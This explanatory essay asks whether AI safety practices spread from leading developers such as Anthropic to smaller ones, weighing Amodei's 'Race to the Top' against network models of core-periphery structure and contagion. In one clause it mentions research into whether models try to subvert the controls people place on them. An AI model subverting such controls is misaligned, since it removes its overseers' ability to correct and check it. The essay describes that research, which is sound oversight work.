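# Do AI safety practices spread from core developers to the periphery?

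## The claim that safety practices spread outward from leading developers

Companies that build large AI models try to keep them from doing harm by testing them before release, blocking some kinds of request, and publishing accounts of the risks they found. Laws now require a few of these practices in some places, but many began voluntarily, and companies differ a good deal in which ones they keep. Some people in the field think such practices become common because a few leading developers start them and the rest follow. If that is right, a careful company can make its competitors more careful too, even where no law requires it.

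The clearest recent version of this claim is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He calls the idea the "Race to the Top", by which he means showing by example that responsible practices are possible, then using "market-like forces" to bring them about in the rest of the industry, rather than rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He thinks a leading company does this best because it can pull others upward with more force, though a footnote adds that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

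### The channels

Amodei's essay describes several ways safety practices could spread between companies. Once a company publishes a technical method for making models safer, others can use it. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so competitors adopt similar practices to recruit them. Customers and the media sometimes apply similar pressure. Amodei also expects detailed public analyses of risk to improve outside oversight, though this would influence companies through voters and governments rather than through their rivals.

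He describes recruiting in the most detail. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks every candidate who accepts an offer to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

This works only if the candidate really chose Anthropic because of X and passes the reason on. The rival must then believe it, expect future candidates to feel the same way, and adopt X rather than just become interested in it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts the first step. He argues that because Anthropic hires for cultural fit, a candidate may cite X to fit in, which gives the other company a false impression of how much X matters to recruits.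 He still thinks the effects are usually good. Amodei names no company and gives no count in this passage, so readers cannot check how often interested companies adopted X.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024), Amodei's example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is going on inside an AI model by examining its internal parts. Anthropic set up an early team, published the results, and got no commercial use out of the work for three or four years. Other companies then started their own interpretability teams. Amodei says some found the work inspiring, while others worried about looking less responsible than a competitor. He adds that each time other companies adopt one of Anthropic's practices, Anthropic loses an advantage and has to find something new to lead on.

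A company that adopts a safety practice because it fears looking irresponsible only needs to be seen doing it, so it has less reason to do it well than a company that finds the practice inspiring.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, describes two ways a company can influence its competitors' safety practices. Both come from 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. The first is to make a risk-reducing measure so cheap and practical that competitors have little reason to refuse it. The second is the race to the top, in which a company's reputation for responsibility brings it recruits or other benefits and its competitors have to respond. They may respond with measures the first company never thought of. The pressure then spreads without the original practice, so counting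 only copies of that practice would miss the effect.

### An interested party's account

Amodei has a commercial interest in being believed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's aim as making safety something on which AI companies compete. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares. Karnofsky is no more neutral, as he acknowledges, because he is married to Anthropic's president.

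Anthropic's case for its own existence also depends heavily on this claim. Amodei argues that the company can make the overall risk from AI lower than if it had never been founded, but he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Other companies can offset the harm from this acceleration by following Anthropic's example and behaving better, but if they don't, the field still speeds up without much of the benefit he weighs against it.

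The claim could still be true, and people outside Anthropic hold versions of it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, credits Anthropic with publishing the first policy of its kind for managing catastrophic risks and counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. It hopes that others will also copy the newest parts of Anthropic's policy.

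The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* distinguishes pressure to be safer from an assurance that nobody acts unsafely, and its author knows of no case in which Anthropic claimed that a race to the top provides the latter. The Race to the Top requires only that a leader's example makes others more likely to adopt a practice, so a few companies that never follow would not refute it.

### Developers, practices and ties

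A developer is an organisation that trains AI models. Well-known developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and, in China, DeepSeek. Safety researchers study how these models go wrong and what to do about it. Some work at developers, for example on Anthropic's interpretability team, and others work at outside organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, or Apollo Research, which investigates whether models try to subvert the controls people place on them.

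A safety practice is a repeatable thing that a developer or researcher does to find, reduce or disclose risks from AI systems. A few examples:

- Before release, a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.
- A developer runs classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out, and block dangerous material.
- A developer publishes regular reports on what its models can do, how they might cause harm, and which protections are in place.

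A frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy for testing for severe risks and responding to them, can combine several such practices. Because a practice must be repeatable, some well-known acts of caution don't count. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months. That was a single decision, whereas a standing rule against releasing any model before its test results are in would be a practice.

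Adopting a practice involves two events, announcing it and carrying it out, which need separate counts because a company may carry it out long after announcing it, or never. The gap can be short. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in mid-October that the access had begun. The highlights that Wiblin published from his interview with Karnofsky draw a comparison with animal welfare, where campaigners pressed grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. The pledges came quickly once a few firms had made them, but Karnofsky put adherence at about 50%, maybe more. At 50% adherence, a study that counted pledges would find about twice as much change as one that counted only the pledges companies kept.

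Diffusion is the spread of a practice through a population as members adopt it one after another. A network is a set of members and the ties between them. A tie is any link through which influence could pass, such as a staff move, a joint paper, a shared forum or a close reading of a competitor's documents. Amodei's recruits create brief ties, because a candidate with two offers carries news from one company to the other. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a pilot that will create stronger ties. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal use.

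A tie makes influence possible but doesn't guarantee it. Those six people may change how OpenAI tests its models, OpenAI may change how Apollo tests models, or neither organization may change its practices.

### Four premises

Without the racing metaphor, the claim that safety practices spread outward from leading developers rests on four premises:

1. The field has a core and a periphery.
2. Adoption by one member causes adoption by others.
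3. This influence is stronger outward, from core to periphery, than inward.
4. Safety practices behave this way too, and not only the products, technologies and habits that people have studied in other fields.

The claim could be wrong in two ways. Developers might constantly copy one another's safety practices without any group of them forming a core, or there might be a clear core whose members take most of their safety ideas from elsewhere.

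The core of a field is the set of members with dense ties to one another and ties to the rest, while members of the periphery have ties to the core but hardly any among themselves. Amodei writes of a "leading company", but a company can lead in sales or model quality and still have few ties to others. His recruiting channel runs between companies that make offers to the same people, and those companies are likely to be close to one another at the top of the industry. A developer that never loses a candidate to Anthropic doesn't hear why candidates go there. Interpretability teams at two or three large rivals would therefore show influence within the core at most, and would leave open whether practices reach the periphery. The premise that the field has a core and a periphery would be doubtful if ties turned out to be spread fairly evenly, or if the field consisted of several clusters with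 little contact between them, such as an American and a Chinese one, each with its own centre.

The usual evidence that one company's adoption of a safety practice causes others to adopt it is that the others did so afterward. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety framework in February, it wrote that the original had encouraged other companies, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This order of events is consistent with copying, but also with other explanations, such as companies with similar worries reaching similar answers at about the same time, or outside pressure on all of them. The same announcement lists rules in California, New York and the European Union that have started to require such frameworks, and a company that publishes one to comply with the law may not be imitating anyone.

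It is just as hard to tell whether the embedding of outside evaluators in autumn 2026 spread from Anthropic. After Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called on every frontier company to do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI cited a White House accord when it signed up four outside assessors in November. OpenAI did not mention the pledge that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in response to Anthropic's. It would count against the causal premise if a supposed follower had drawn up its plans before the leader moved, or if adoptions clustered around new laws and summits and showed no relation to what competitors had done.

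The claim implies that leading developers influence other companies more than those companies influence them, but influence could run equally in both directions. Amodei said at the CFR event that Anthropic had often led and other companies had followed, but he added "Not always" and said that Anthropic sometimes follows when they do something great. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said Anthropic tries to quickly adopt good practices that others invent, and that it could learn from OpenAI's model spec, a document setting out how OpenAI's models should behave.

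Ideas also come from people who don't build models. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the basic idea behind Anthropic's framework, well before he joined the company. Whether the practice spread outward from Anthropic therefore depends on whether one starts from the first published framework or from the earlier idea, which came to the company from outside. Evidence that leading developers regularly adopted practices from smaller companies and outside researchers, at least as readily as those groups adopted theirs, would count against the claim that practices spread outward. Strong influence from leading developers could also do harm, since a leader that loosened its commitments could prompt others to loosen theirs.

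Safety practices may not spread the way other technologies do. People adopt a faster machine or a better drug largely because it benefits them, whereas a safety practice often requires money or time from the adopter and protects somebody else. The practices that have spread furthest in AI are difficult to interpret as evidence on this question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and constitutional AI, which has a model judge answers against a written set of principles, have both spread throughout the industry. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky reports the objection that their success shows they are not really about safety, because they make models more useful and companies would have wanted them anyway.

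Interpretability is a better test because, by Amodei's account, competitors took it up even though it earned nothing for years. Still, starting a research team costs a large company little compared with delaying a product. The most informative test would be practices that require a developer to give up speed or revenue for little return. If those practices stay with the company that started them, or spread only on paper, while cheap and profitable ones spread everywhere, then the ordinary account of how innovations spread does not extend to costly safety practices.

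## What makes part of a network a core

Whether AI developers form a core and a periphery depends partly on how a core is defined, and network researchers have never agreed on one definition. In *A Comprehensive Review of Core-Periphery and Community Detection Paradigms*, Ansari and Pawanesh (2025) call finding core-periphery structures an ill-posed problem. Most definitions start from a dense core surrounded by a sparser periphery, but they differ on how complete the ties within the core must be and how much contact peripheral members may have with one another.

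An invented network of nine developers shows where the definitions agree and where they part. Developers A, B and C all have ties to one another. Each also has ties to two smaller developers: A to A1 and A2, B to B1 and B2, and C to C1 and C2. There are no other ties. The density of a set of pairs is the share of those pairs that have a tie, and this network has three densities:

- Among A, B and C, 3 of 3 possible ties exist.
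- Between those three and the six smaller developers, 6 of 18 exist.
- Among the six smaller developers, 0 of 15 exist.

### The ideal pattern

*Models of core/periphery structures* (Borgatti and Everett, 1999) gives the best-known formal definition. In its ideal pattern, every core member has a tie to every other member of the network, and peripheral members have no ties to one another. The pattern extends a star, in which one central member has ties to everyone else, by allowing several such members.

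Real networks only approximate this ideal pattern, so Borgatti and Everett measure how close they come. For a proposed division into core and periphery, they list a 1 for each pair that has a tie and a 0 for each pair that doesn't, then list the values the same pairs would have in the ideal pattern. The fit is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, which equals 1 when they match exactly. If nobody has proposed a division, a computer searches for the one with the highest correlation.

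With A, B and C as the core, the ideal pattern has 21 ties and leaves the other 15 pairs unconnected. The actual network has nine of those 21 ties and no others, so the correlation is (9 × 15 − 0 × 12) / √(9 × 27 × 21 × 15), or 0.49. No other division scores higher, but 0.49 is low for a network that looks like a textbook case. This is because in the ideal pattern every small developer has ties to all three core members, and here each has a tie to only one.

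Borgatti and Everett considered two alternative patterns. The first has ties only within the core and gives a correlation of 0.52 for the nine-developer network. They objected that a periphery with no ties to the core is hardly related to it. The second, which they recommend, leaves out core-periphery pairs and tests only whether the core is dense and the periphery has no internal ties. It gives 1.00. All three patterns put A, B and C in the core, but the fit ranges from middling to perfect, so a correlation reported for real AI developers would mean little without knowing which pattern was used. When Borgatti and Everett analysed another researcher's data on citations among social work journals, switching from the original pattern to the recommended one raised the fit from 0.54 to 0.86.

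Even the recommended version calls for a tie between every pair of core members. *Revising the Borgatti-Everett core-periphery model* argues that this is often too strict and proposes requiring only a proportion of the possible ties. That would suit an industry in which two leading rivals may avoid each other while both deal with everyone else.

### Tie probabilities and layers

A block model replaces the all-or-nothing pattern with probabilities. It assigns each member to a group and assumes that the chance of a tie between two members depends only on their groups. Zhang, Martin and Newman (2014), in *Identification of core-periphery structure in networks*, define core-periphery structure by the order of these chances:

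core-core > core-periphery > periphery-periphery

In the nine-developer network, the observed densities are 1, 0.33 and 0, which satisfy the definition. To find a core in real data, Zhang and colleagues look for the groups and probabilities that make the observed ties most likely. For the nine developers, this method again puts A, B and C in the core.

This ordering does not determine how well the core connects to the periphery. Polanco and Newman (2023), in *Hierarchical core-periphery structure in networks*, found that the core of an airline network was densely connected internally but only sparsely connected to outlying airports, whereas the core of a network of political blogs was strongly connected to the whole network. If the AI industry resembled the airline network, a safety practice would have many routes between leading developers but few routes to the periphery.

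Another family of methods divides a network into layers. The k-core is the largest set of members who each have at least k ties to others in the set. Repeatedly removing developers with fewer than two remaining ties leaves the 2-core of the nine-developer network. The six smaller developers drop out, and A, B and C stay because each still has two ties. There is no 3-core, so the innermost layer is again A, B and C.

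Now suppose two small developers, A1 and A2, write a paper together, which adds one tie. Each now has two ties, so neither drops out under the layered method, and this one paper moves both into the 2-core with A, B and C. The two-group methods still choose only A, B and C. Their recommended correlation falls to 0.84, but no other division scores higher.

Gallagher, Young and Foucault Welles (2020), in *A Clarified Typology of Core-Periphery Structure in Networks*, showed that such disagreements are common. They applied Borgatti and Everett's two-block model and the k-core method to 142 real networks and measured the distance between the resulting divisions. The median distance was 35% of the maximum possible. The methods agreed relatively more on social networks, but almost always disagreed strongly on authorship networks, which researchers might well use to map AI safety.

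Gallagher and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing two structures. In a hub-and-spoke structure, peripheral members connect to the core more than to each other. In a layered structure, the chance of a tie between two members depends only on the layer of the one further out, so an outer member is as likely to have a tie to a member of its own layer as to a core member. The original nine-developer network is clearly hub-and-spoke, since a third of core-periphery pairs have ties and no peripheral pairs do, even though the k-core method finds the same three members. Defining the periphery as members with ties to the core but hardly any to each other means choosing the hub-and-spoke structure.

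This choice can change how much the periphery seems to matter. Gallagher and colleagues studied 74,214 people who posted or shared posts with the hashtag #MeToo during 12 hours in October 2017. They removed people from the periphery inward and tracked how many followers the remaining people could reach. The hub-and-spoke model fitted the network better than any layered model. The best layered model badly underestimated the periphery's contribution compared with the hub-and-spoke model, with an error of 63% at one cut-off. A researcher who picked the wrong structure for AI developers could similarly misjudge how much smaller companies help a practice spread.

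### When a core is no more than chance

*Statistical inference for core-periphery structures* (2025) points out that most algorithms for finding a core divide any network into core and periphery, even one generated by a process that has no such structure. A list of "core" AI developers produced by such an algorithm is therefore not evidence that the industry has a core.

Borgatti and Everett offer a significance test, but it works only for a division proposed in advance. They used it to test whether the males in a troop of monkeys formed the core of its interactions. The correlation was 0.206, which was not significant. If a computer had chosen the division to maximise the fit, the result would have been significant every time. A researcher can therefore use the test if they name three leading AI companies as the core before looking at the ties, but not if they pick the best-fitting three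 afterwards.

Any such test also needs a baseline, and a group that counts as a core under one baseline may not under another. *Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network* (Kojaku and Masuda, 2017) compares a network with random ones in which each member keeps its number of ties but the partners change. Each tie has two ends. In the nine-developer network, A, B and C hold 12 of the 18 ends, so if the ends joined at random, about 8 of those 12 would connect to another core end. Only 6 do, so the three have fewer ties to one another than expected under this baseline.

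Kojaku and Masuda prove that when a method divides a network into one core and one periphery, extra ties inside the core require extra ties inside the periphery, which a periphery should not have. The number of tie ends in each group is fixed, so extra ties inside the core leave fewer between the core and the periphery, and the periphery must make up its number with ties among its own members. In a well-known network of 34 karate club members, the group that the standard algorithm labels as the core had 10 tie ends joined inside it, when 26.25 were expected.

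Their random networks allow a member to have a tie to itself or several ties to the same partner. This hardly matters in a large network, but it does among nine developers. Their point is even clearer without such ties. If three developers have four ties each and six have one each, the three must all connect to one another and each have ties to two of the other six. The nine tie counts are therefore enough to identify the core and the ties within it.

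Zhang and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, since core members typically do have more ties. Elliott, Chiu and colleagues (2020) add in *Core–periphery structure in directed networks* that controlling for tie counts can hide much of the structure. The right baseline depends on the claim. Tie counts may be enough to support the claim that a practice spreads outward just because a few developers have many contacts. A stricter test is needed to show that leading developers seek each other out, and so share practices among themselves more than their many contacts would imply.

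### Groups that resemble a core

Small changes to the nine-developer network produce groups that people might easily call a core. In the table, the "inner group" is A, B and C, except in the last row, where it also includes their three counterparts in a second country.

| Network | Ties within the inner group | Ties between it and the rest | Ties within the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original nine developers | 3 of 3 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 15 |
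| The six smaller developers also form a ring | 3 of 3 | 6 of 18 | 6 of 15 |
| A, B and C have no ties to one another | 0 of 3 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 15 |
| A second, identical nine in another country | 6 of 15 | 12 of 72 | 0 of 66 |

A rich club is a group of members with many ties who also have ties to one another. *Structure and dynamics of core/periphery networks* (Csermely, London and colleagues, 2013) gives the usual measure, which is the share of possible ties that exist among members with more than k ties. In the original network, A, B and C are the only developers with more than one tie, and all of their mutual ties exist, so they score 1. But the measure leaves out all other ties. If the six smaller developers form a ring, each of them has three ties, while A, B and C still have four each and remain a rich club. Now 40% of the pairs among the smaller developers have ties, compared with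 33% of the pairs between them and A, B and C, so the ordering that defines a core and periphery no longer holds.

A set of central members does not have to form a core either. Centrality is a property of each member, such as its number of ties or how often it lies on the shortest path between others. If A, B and C had no ties to one another, they would still be the most connected developers, but each would be the hub of a separate trio, and a practice that began at A could never reach B. Borgatti and Everett call a set of central members without mutual ties an "empty core". Similarly, an outside evaluator that works with two developers who otherwise have no contact may be vital as a bridge without belonging to any dense group.

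A community is a group whose members have many ties to one another and relatively few to outsiders. A method that looks for one core can mistakenly combine the cores of two separate communities. Suppose that a second country has nine developers with the same pattern of ties and that no tie crosses the border. If a researcher treats the six leading developers as one core, the densities are 0.40 within the core, 0.17 between the core and the periphery, and 0 within the periphery, which still satisfies the block-model ordering. The recommended correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.59, but that could pass for a moderately good fit. Anyone using such a result should check that the supposed core is connected, because here the three leading developers in one country have no ties to the three in the other.

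Treating the two countries separately describes the network better and changes the result of Kojaku and Masuda's test. Given the tie counts in the 18-developer network, we would expect 4 of the 12 tie ends held by A, B and C to connect within the group, but 6 do. Each national core is now denser than expected by chance, which was impossible without a second core and periphery.

Two cores may also share a periphery, as they would if small companies dealt with leading developers in both countries. Polanco and Newman studied 105 political books that the same customers often bought, and found one core of left-leaning books, another of right-leaning books, and a single periphery around both. Whole communities can also be core or peripheral. *Community-level core-periphery structures in collaboration networks* (Geremia, De Stefano and Fop, 2025) presents a method for sorting groups of co-authors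 into core and peripheral ones, and applies it to 2,691 Italian academics in statistics, business and sociology.

High status also differs from core membership, because a developer can have it without having any ties. A tenth laboratory might have the best models and the best reputation, yet join no forums, exchange no staff with the others and publish nothing. *Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (Rombach, Porter and colleagues, 2013) requires a core member to be well connected both to the rest of the core and to the periphery, so this laboratory would not qualify. Other developers might want to imitate it, but they would have no way to learn what it does.

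If the laboratory publishes its safety policy and all nine developers read it closely, it gains a tie to each of them, because close reading counts as a tie. It then joins A, B and C in the core of a network that combines these ties with the others, and the recommended correlation is still 1.00. But it remains isolated in a network of staff moves alone, so whether a company belongs to the core depends on which kinds of tie the network includes.

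### Ties and the direction of influence

The definitions so far ignore the direction of ties, so they can't be used to distinguish outward influence from inward influence. In the nine-developer network, a practice might begin at A, pass to B and C, and then reach the six smaller developers. It might also begin at C2, pass to C, and reach the rest from there. Or A, B and C might regularly pick up ideas from their smaller contacts and trade them with each other, without passing anything back. The nine ties and the three densities would be the same in all three cases.

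A core can be well placed in a network without having much more influence than the periphery. In *Identifying influential node groups in networks with core-periphery structure*, Bae, Knight and Eom (2024) found that the relative influence of cores varies widely across real networks, as do the connections within cores and between cores and the periphery.

A directed network uses arrows to show the direction of each tie. If the six ties between core and periphery all pointed outward, 6 of 18 possible arrows would run from core to periphery and 0 of 18 would run back. Reversing the arrows would swap those numbers but leave the undirected density at 6 of 18. Direction can also change which nodes belong to the core. When Borgatti and Everett kept the direction of citations in the social work journal data, one journal dropped out of the core because it cited most of the core journals but only one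 journal cited it. Peripheral journals also cited the core far more often than core journals cited them.

Elliott and colleagues go further and split both the core and the periphery by direction, which gives four groups:

- **Core-out** members send ties to one another and to both of the receiving groups.
- **Core-in** members have ties among themselves and receive ties from both of the sending groups.
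- **Periphery-in** members only receive ties, and these come from core-out.
- **Periphery-out** members only send ties, and these go to core-in.

They applied this scheme to the hiring of computer science faculty at 205 American and Canadian institutions, with an arrow from the university where someone earned a doctorate to the one that hired them. Core-out included Harvard, Stanford and MIT. Periphery-in looked like a second tier that hired from those universities without supplying academics in return. The core-in universities were all Canadian. They had strong ties among themselves and also recruited from the top American universities. Periphery-out was only weakly connected and did not fit the pattern well.

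The Canadian universities show that a dense group in a network can be a place where people arrive from elsewhere. If a map of AI companies doesn't show the direction of staff moves, readers could mistake such a group for the source. Including the direction would show whether a group mainly supplies researchers to other developers or mainly takes them in.

The direction of a tie can differ from the direction of influence. If A1 studies A's safety framework, the arrow for reading runs from A1 to A, but any influence runs from A to A1. A staff move from A to A1 is even harder to interpret, because the arrow doesn't show whether the newcomer changes any of A1's practices or how much weight A1 gives to what the newcomer knows.

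## What it means for influence to be asymmetric

People who think influence flows outward from leading developers could mean any of three things:

- More ties point outward, from core to periphery, than inward.
- Each tie carries more weight outward, because a peripheral developer takes its core contact more seriously than the contact takes it.
- A practice that starts in the core reaches more members in the end than one that starts in the periphery.

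Each of these needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false.

*Core-Periphery in Networks* (2014) distinguishes the core's influence on the periphery, the periphery's influence on the core, and the influence each group has on itself. Its axioms require that the core's influence on the periphery dominate the periphery's influence on itself, and that the core's influence on itself withstand influence from the periphery. A group of AI developers that set the practices of everyone around it but took many of its own from outside would satisfy only the first requirement.

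### Averaging the views of one's contacts

Morris DeGroot published a simple model of weight in 1974. Each member of a network starts with a view that a number can express, such as how many weeks a developer should test a model before release. In every round, each member replaces its view with a weighted average of the views its contacts held in the round before, and it may include its own. The weights are shares of a member's attention, so they add up to 1, and they never change. If T<sub>ij</sub> is the share of i's attention that goes to j, and p(t) lists everyone's views after t rounds, then

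p(t) = T p(t − 1)

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, set out when this process leads everyone to the same view. Attention must run from every member to every other, directly or through intermediaries. The views must also not oscillate forever, as they would if two members listened only to each other and kept swapping. The shared final view is then a weighted average of the starting views. A member's weight in that average is its influence, s, which satisfies

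s<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub> T<sub>ij</sub>

In words, a member's influence is the total attention it receives, with attention from influential members counting for more.

If all ties are mutual and members divide their attention equally among their contacts, a member's influence is its number of ties divided by the sum of everyone's ties. In the nine-developer network, A, B and C have four ties each and the six smaller developers have one each, for a total of 18. Each core member therefore has an influence of 4/18, and each peripheral member has 1/18.

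Suppose A favours 13 weeks of testing and the other eight developers favour 4. After one round, A1 and A2 favour 13 weeks, because they listen only to A. B and C favour 6.25 weeks. A drops to 4 weeks, because it has heard only from developers who favoured 4. The views keep shifting until all nine settle on 6 weeks. If A1 had favoured 13 weeks instead of A, they would have settled on 4.5 weeks.

The tie between A and A1 runs both ways, but A1 gives all of its attention to A, while A gives only a quarter of its attention to A1, so A influences A1 more than A1 influences A. Finding that large and small developers exchange equal numbers of staff and papers therefore would not show that they influence each other equally.

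This result depends on how developers divide their attention. If each counts its own view as one more contact, a core member's influence falls to 5/27 and a peripheral member's rises to 2/27. If instead each smaller developer gives a quarter of its attention to its core contact and the rest to its own view, while A, B and C behave as they did at first, all nine developers have an influence of 1/9. This is because every tie then carries the same weight in both directions. A still has four times as many ties as A1, but the group would settle on 5 weeks whichever of them had favoured 13.

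A smaller developer can determine everyone's view even when most ties point outward. Suppose that A, B and C ignore the smaller developers, except that C listens to C2, and that C2 listens to nobody. The other five smaller developers still listen to their core contacts. Five ties now point outward and one points inward, yet everyone ends up with C2's view, because C2 never changes its view and the rest receive it through C. An outside research group that publishes a testing method and takes no advice from companies could have this kind of influence, although real companies are unlikely to keep listening forever.

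Golub and Jackson also study when such a group reaches the truth, assuming that each member starts with an independent estimate that is imperfect but right on average. As the network grows, the final view approaches the truth if and only if the most influential member's influence shrinks to zero. A few hubs can prevent this. If A, B and C shared 300 smaller developers equally instead of six, each would still have an influence of 102/606, or 17%, compared with 0.2% for a smaller developer. If A overrated a safety test, its error would have a 17% weight in everyone's final view, so a strong core can spread its mistakes as effectively as its good practices.

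DeGroot's model, in which each developer averages the views of those it listens to, suits practices that can be adjusted by degrees, such as the length of a test. It fits less well when the decision is closer to yes or no, such as whether to let outside evaluators examine a model before release. The model assumes that a developer with an unusual view always moves its listeners a little, but the only developer to adopt a burdensome practice may persuade nobody.

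### When one example is not enough

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models yes-or-no choices that depend on how many others have already chosen yes. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must choose yes before the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter expects that newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as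 solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

Chance has a similar effect. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city where each of these thresholds is equally common, about half of them would produce no rioters or only one. So the fact that a safety practice never spread beyond the company that started it does not show that other companies opposed it. They might have been almost ready to adopt it. Because the AI industry has so few leading developers, one more willing company could change the result.

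A threshold model can also give some people's behaviour more weight than others'. Granovetter describes someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 people rioting and 52 not. Fifteen of the rioters and five of the others are friends, whose behaviour counts double. The weighted count is therefore 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins in. A developer that gave a respected rival double weight could likewise adopt a practice before half of its contacts had.

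In Granovetter's basic model, everyone responds to the whole crowd. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) studied what happens when people respond only to their own contacts. They call a contagion simple if it can pass from a single source, as diseases and news can, and complex if it requires exposure to at least two different sources rather than repeated exposure to one.

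Centola and Macy expect complex contagion when a behaviour is costly, risky or controversial. Three of their reasons could apply to safety practices:

- The cost of adopting may fall as others adopt. A company that delays a release for testing loses less ground if its rivals delay too.
- An unproven method becomes more credible when several organisations use it.
- An adopter looks less eccentric to investors and customers when it has company.

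The table gives the final number of adopters in the nine-developer network, including those who started the practice, under three rules for what the other developers require before adopting it.

| Who starts the practice | One adopting contact | Half of their contacts | Two adopting contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| A1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 and A2 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 9 | 9 | 3 |
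| A and B1 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| A1, A2 and B1 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

If a developer adopts a practice once one contact has, the practice reaches everyone wherever it starts. It spreads slightly faster from A, reaching the furthest developer in two steps, compared with three from A1.

If developers adopt a practice only after half of their contacts have, A can get A1 and A2 to adopt it, because they have no other contacts, but not B, because only one of B's four contacts has adopted. A1 alone can't get anyone else to adopt it. Bae and colleagues compare reach by dividing the average influence of a core member by that of a peripheral member, and consider the core significantly more influential if the ratio is above 2. If influence is measured by the number of adopters, the ratio is 1 when one contact is enough and 3 when half must adopt. The same network of developers could therefore have a dominant core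 for one practice but not for another.

A practice that stalls with one core adopter can spread to the whole network with two. When A and B both adopt, their four smaller contacts follow. Half of C's contacts have then adopted, so C follows too, and finally C1 and C2. If costly safety practices spread like this, they may need agreement within the core before they get far, and a practice adopted by one leader will stall unless at least one close rival adopts it too. Two adopters may not be enough if developers wait for more than half of their contacts. A and B then still win over their own smaller contacts, but C holds out, and the practice stops at six developers.

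Smaller developers can help bring about that agreement. If A1 and A2 both adopt the practice, they win over A, their shared contact, but the practice then stops. If B1 has also adopted, two of B's four contacts (A and B1) have the practice, and it spreads to all nine developers. The core still has an advantage, because two core members are enough to start a complete spread, while it takes three peripheral members in the right places. But someone who began watching only after A had adopted would see the practice spread outward from the core and miss that it started in the periphery.

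### Shares, numbers and lasting adoption

A developer waits for either a share of its contacts or a fixed number of them to adopt a practice, depending on whether non-adopters count against it. Centola and Macy use a share when non-adopters count against the practice and a number when they are irrelevant. A rival that skips a slow test can put developers that run it at a greater disadvantage, which would suggest a share. If a developer only doubts that the test works, two independent users might convince it, however many others have never tried it.

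If developers adopt a practice only after two of their contacts have, the smaller developers in the example can never adopt it, because each has only one contact. C adopts it after A and B do, but it doesn't spread beyond the core. Centola and Macy likewise find that a hub can't get peripheral members to adopt a practice if they need confirmation from someone else, unless it can compel them. To adopt the practice, the smaller developers would need ties to a second leading developer or to one another.

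Centola and Macy call the number of ties between two neighbourhoods the width of the bridge between them. In their simplest network, a ring in which everyone has a few neighbours on each side, a behaviour that people adopt only after *a* of their contacts have done so needs a bridge of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties to spread. That is one tie if one adopting contact is enough, as in a simple contagion, and three if people need two. By this reasoning, one employee who changes jobs may be enough to tell a distant company about a practice but not to make the company adopt it.

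Having many contacts can even make a developer slower to adopt a practice. In the nine-developer network, A needs two adopting contacts before the share of its contacts that have adopted reaches half, while A1 needs only one. Centola and Macy give the example of a well-connected manager who hears about an innovation early but adopts it late because so many of the manager's other contacts have not adopted it.

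High status doesn't solve the problem either. In a test with 40,000 members, Centola and Macy gave 5,000 of them enough influence to win over all their neighbours unaided, and reduced everyone else's influence to keep the average the same. The behaviour spread no better, because the neighbours had too little influence to pass it on. Similarly, a leading AI company could persuade every company that watches it to adopt a practice without the practice spreading any further.

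*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) later disputed part of this. It found that ties between distant parts of a network speed up the spread if who adopts is partly random. If B occasionally adopted after seeing only A do so, A's example would eventually reach everyone under the rule that requires half. Centola and Macy had also tried random variation and still found that replacing local ties with random ones slowed the spread, but in their version people could also drop the behaviour at random.

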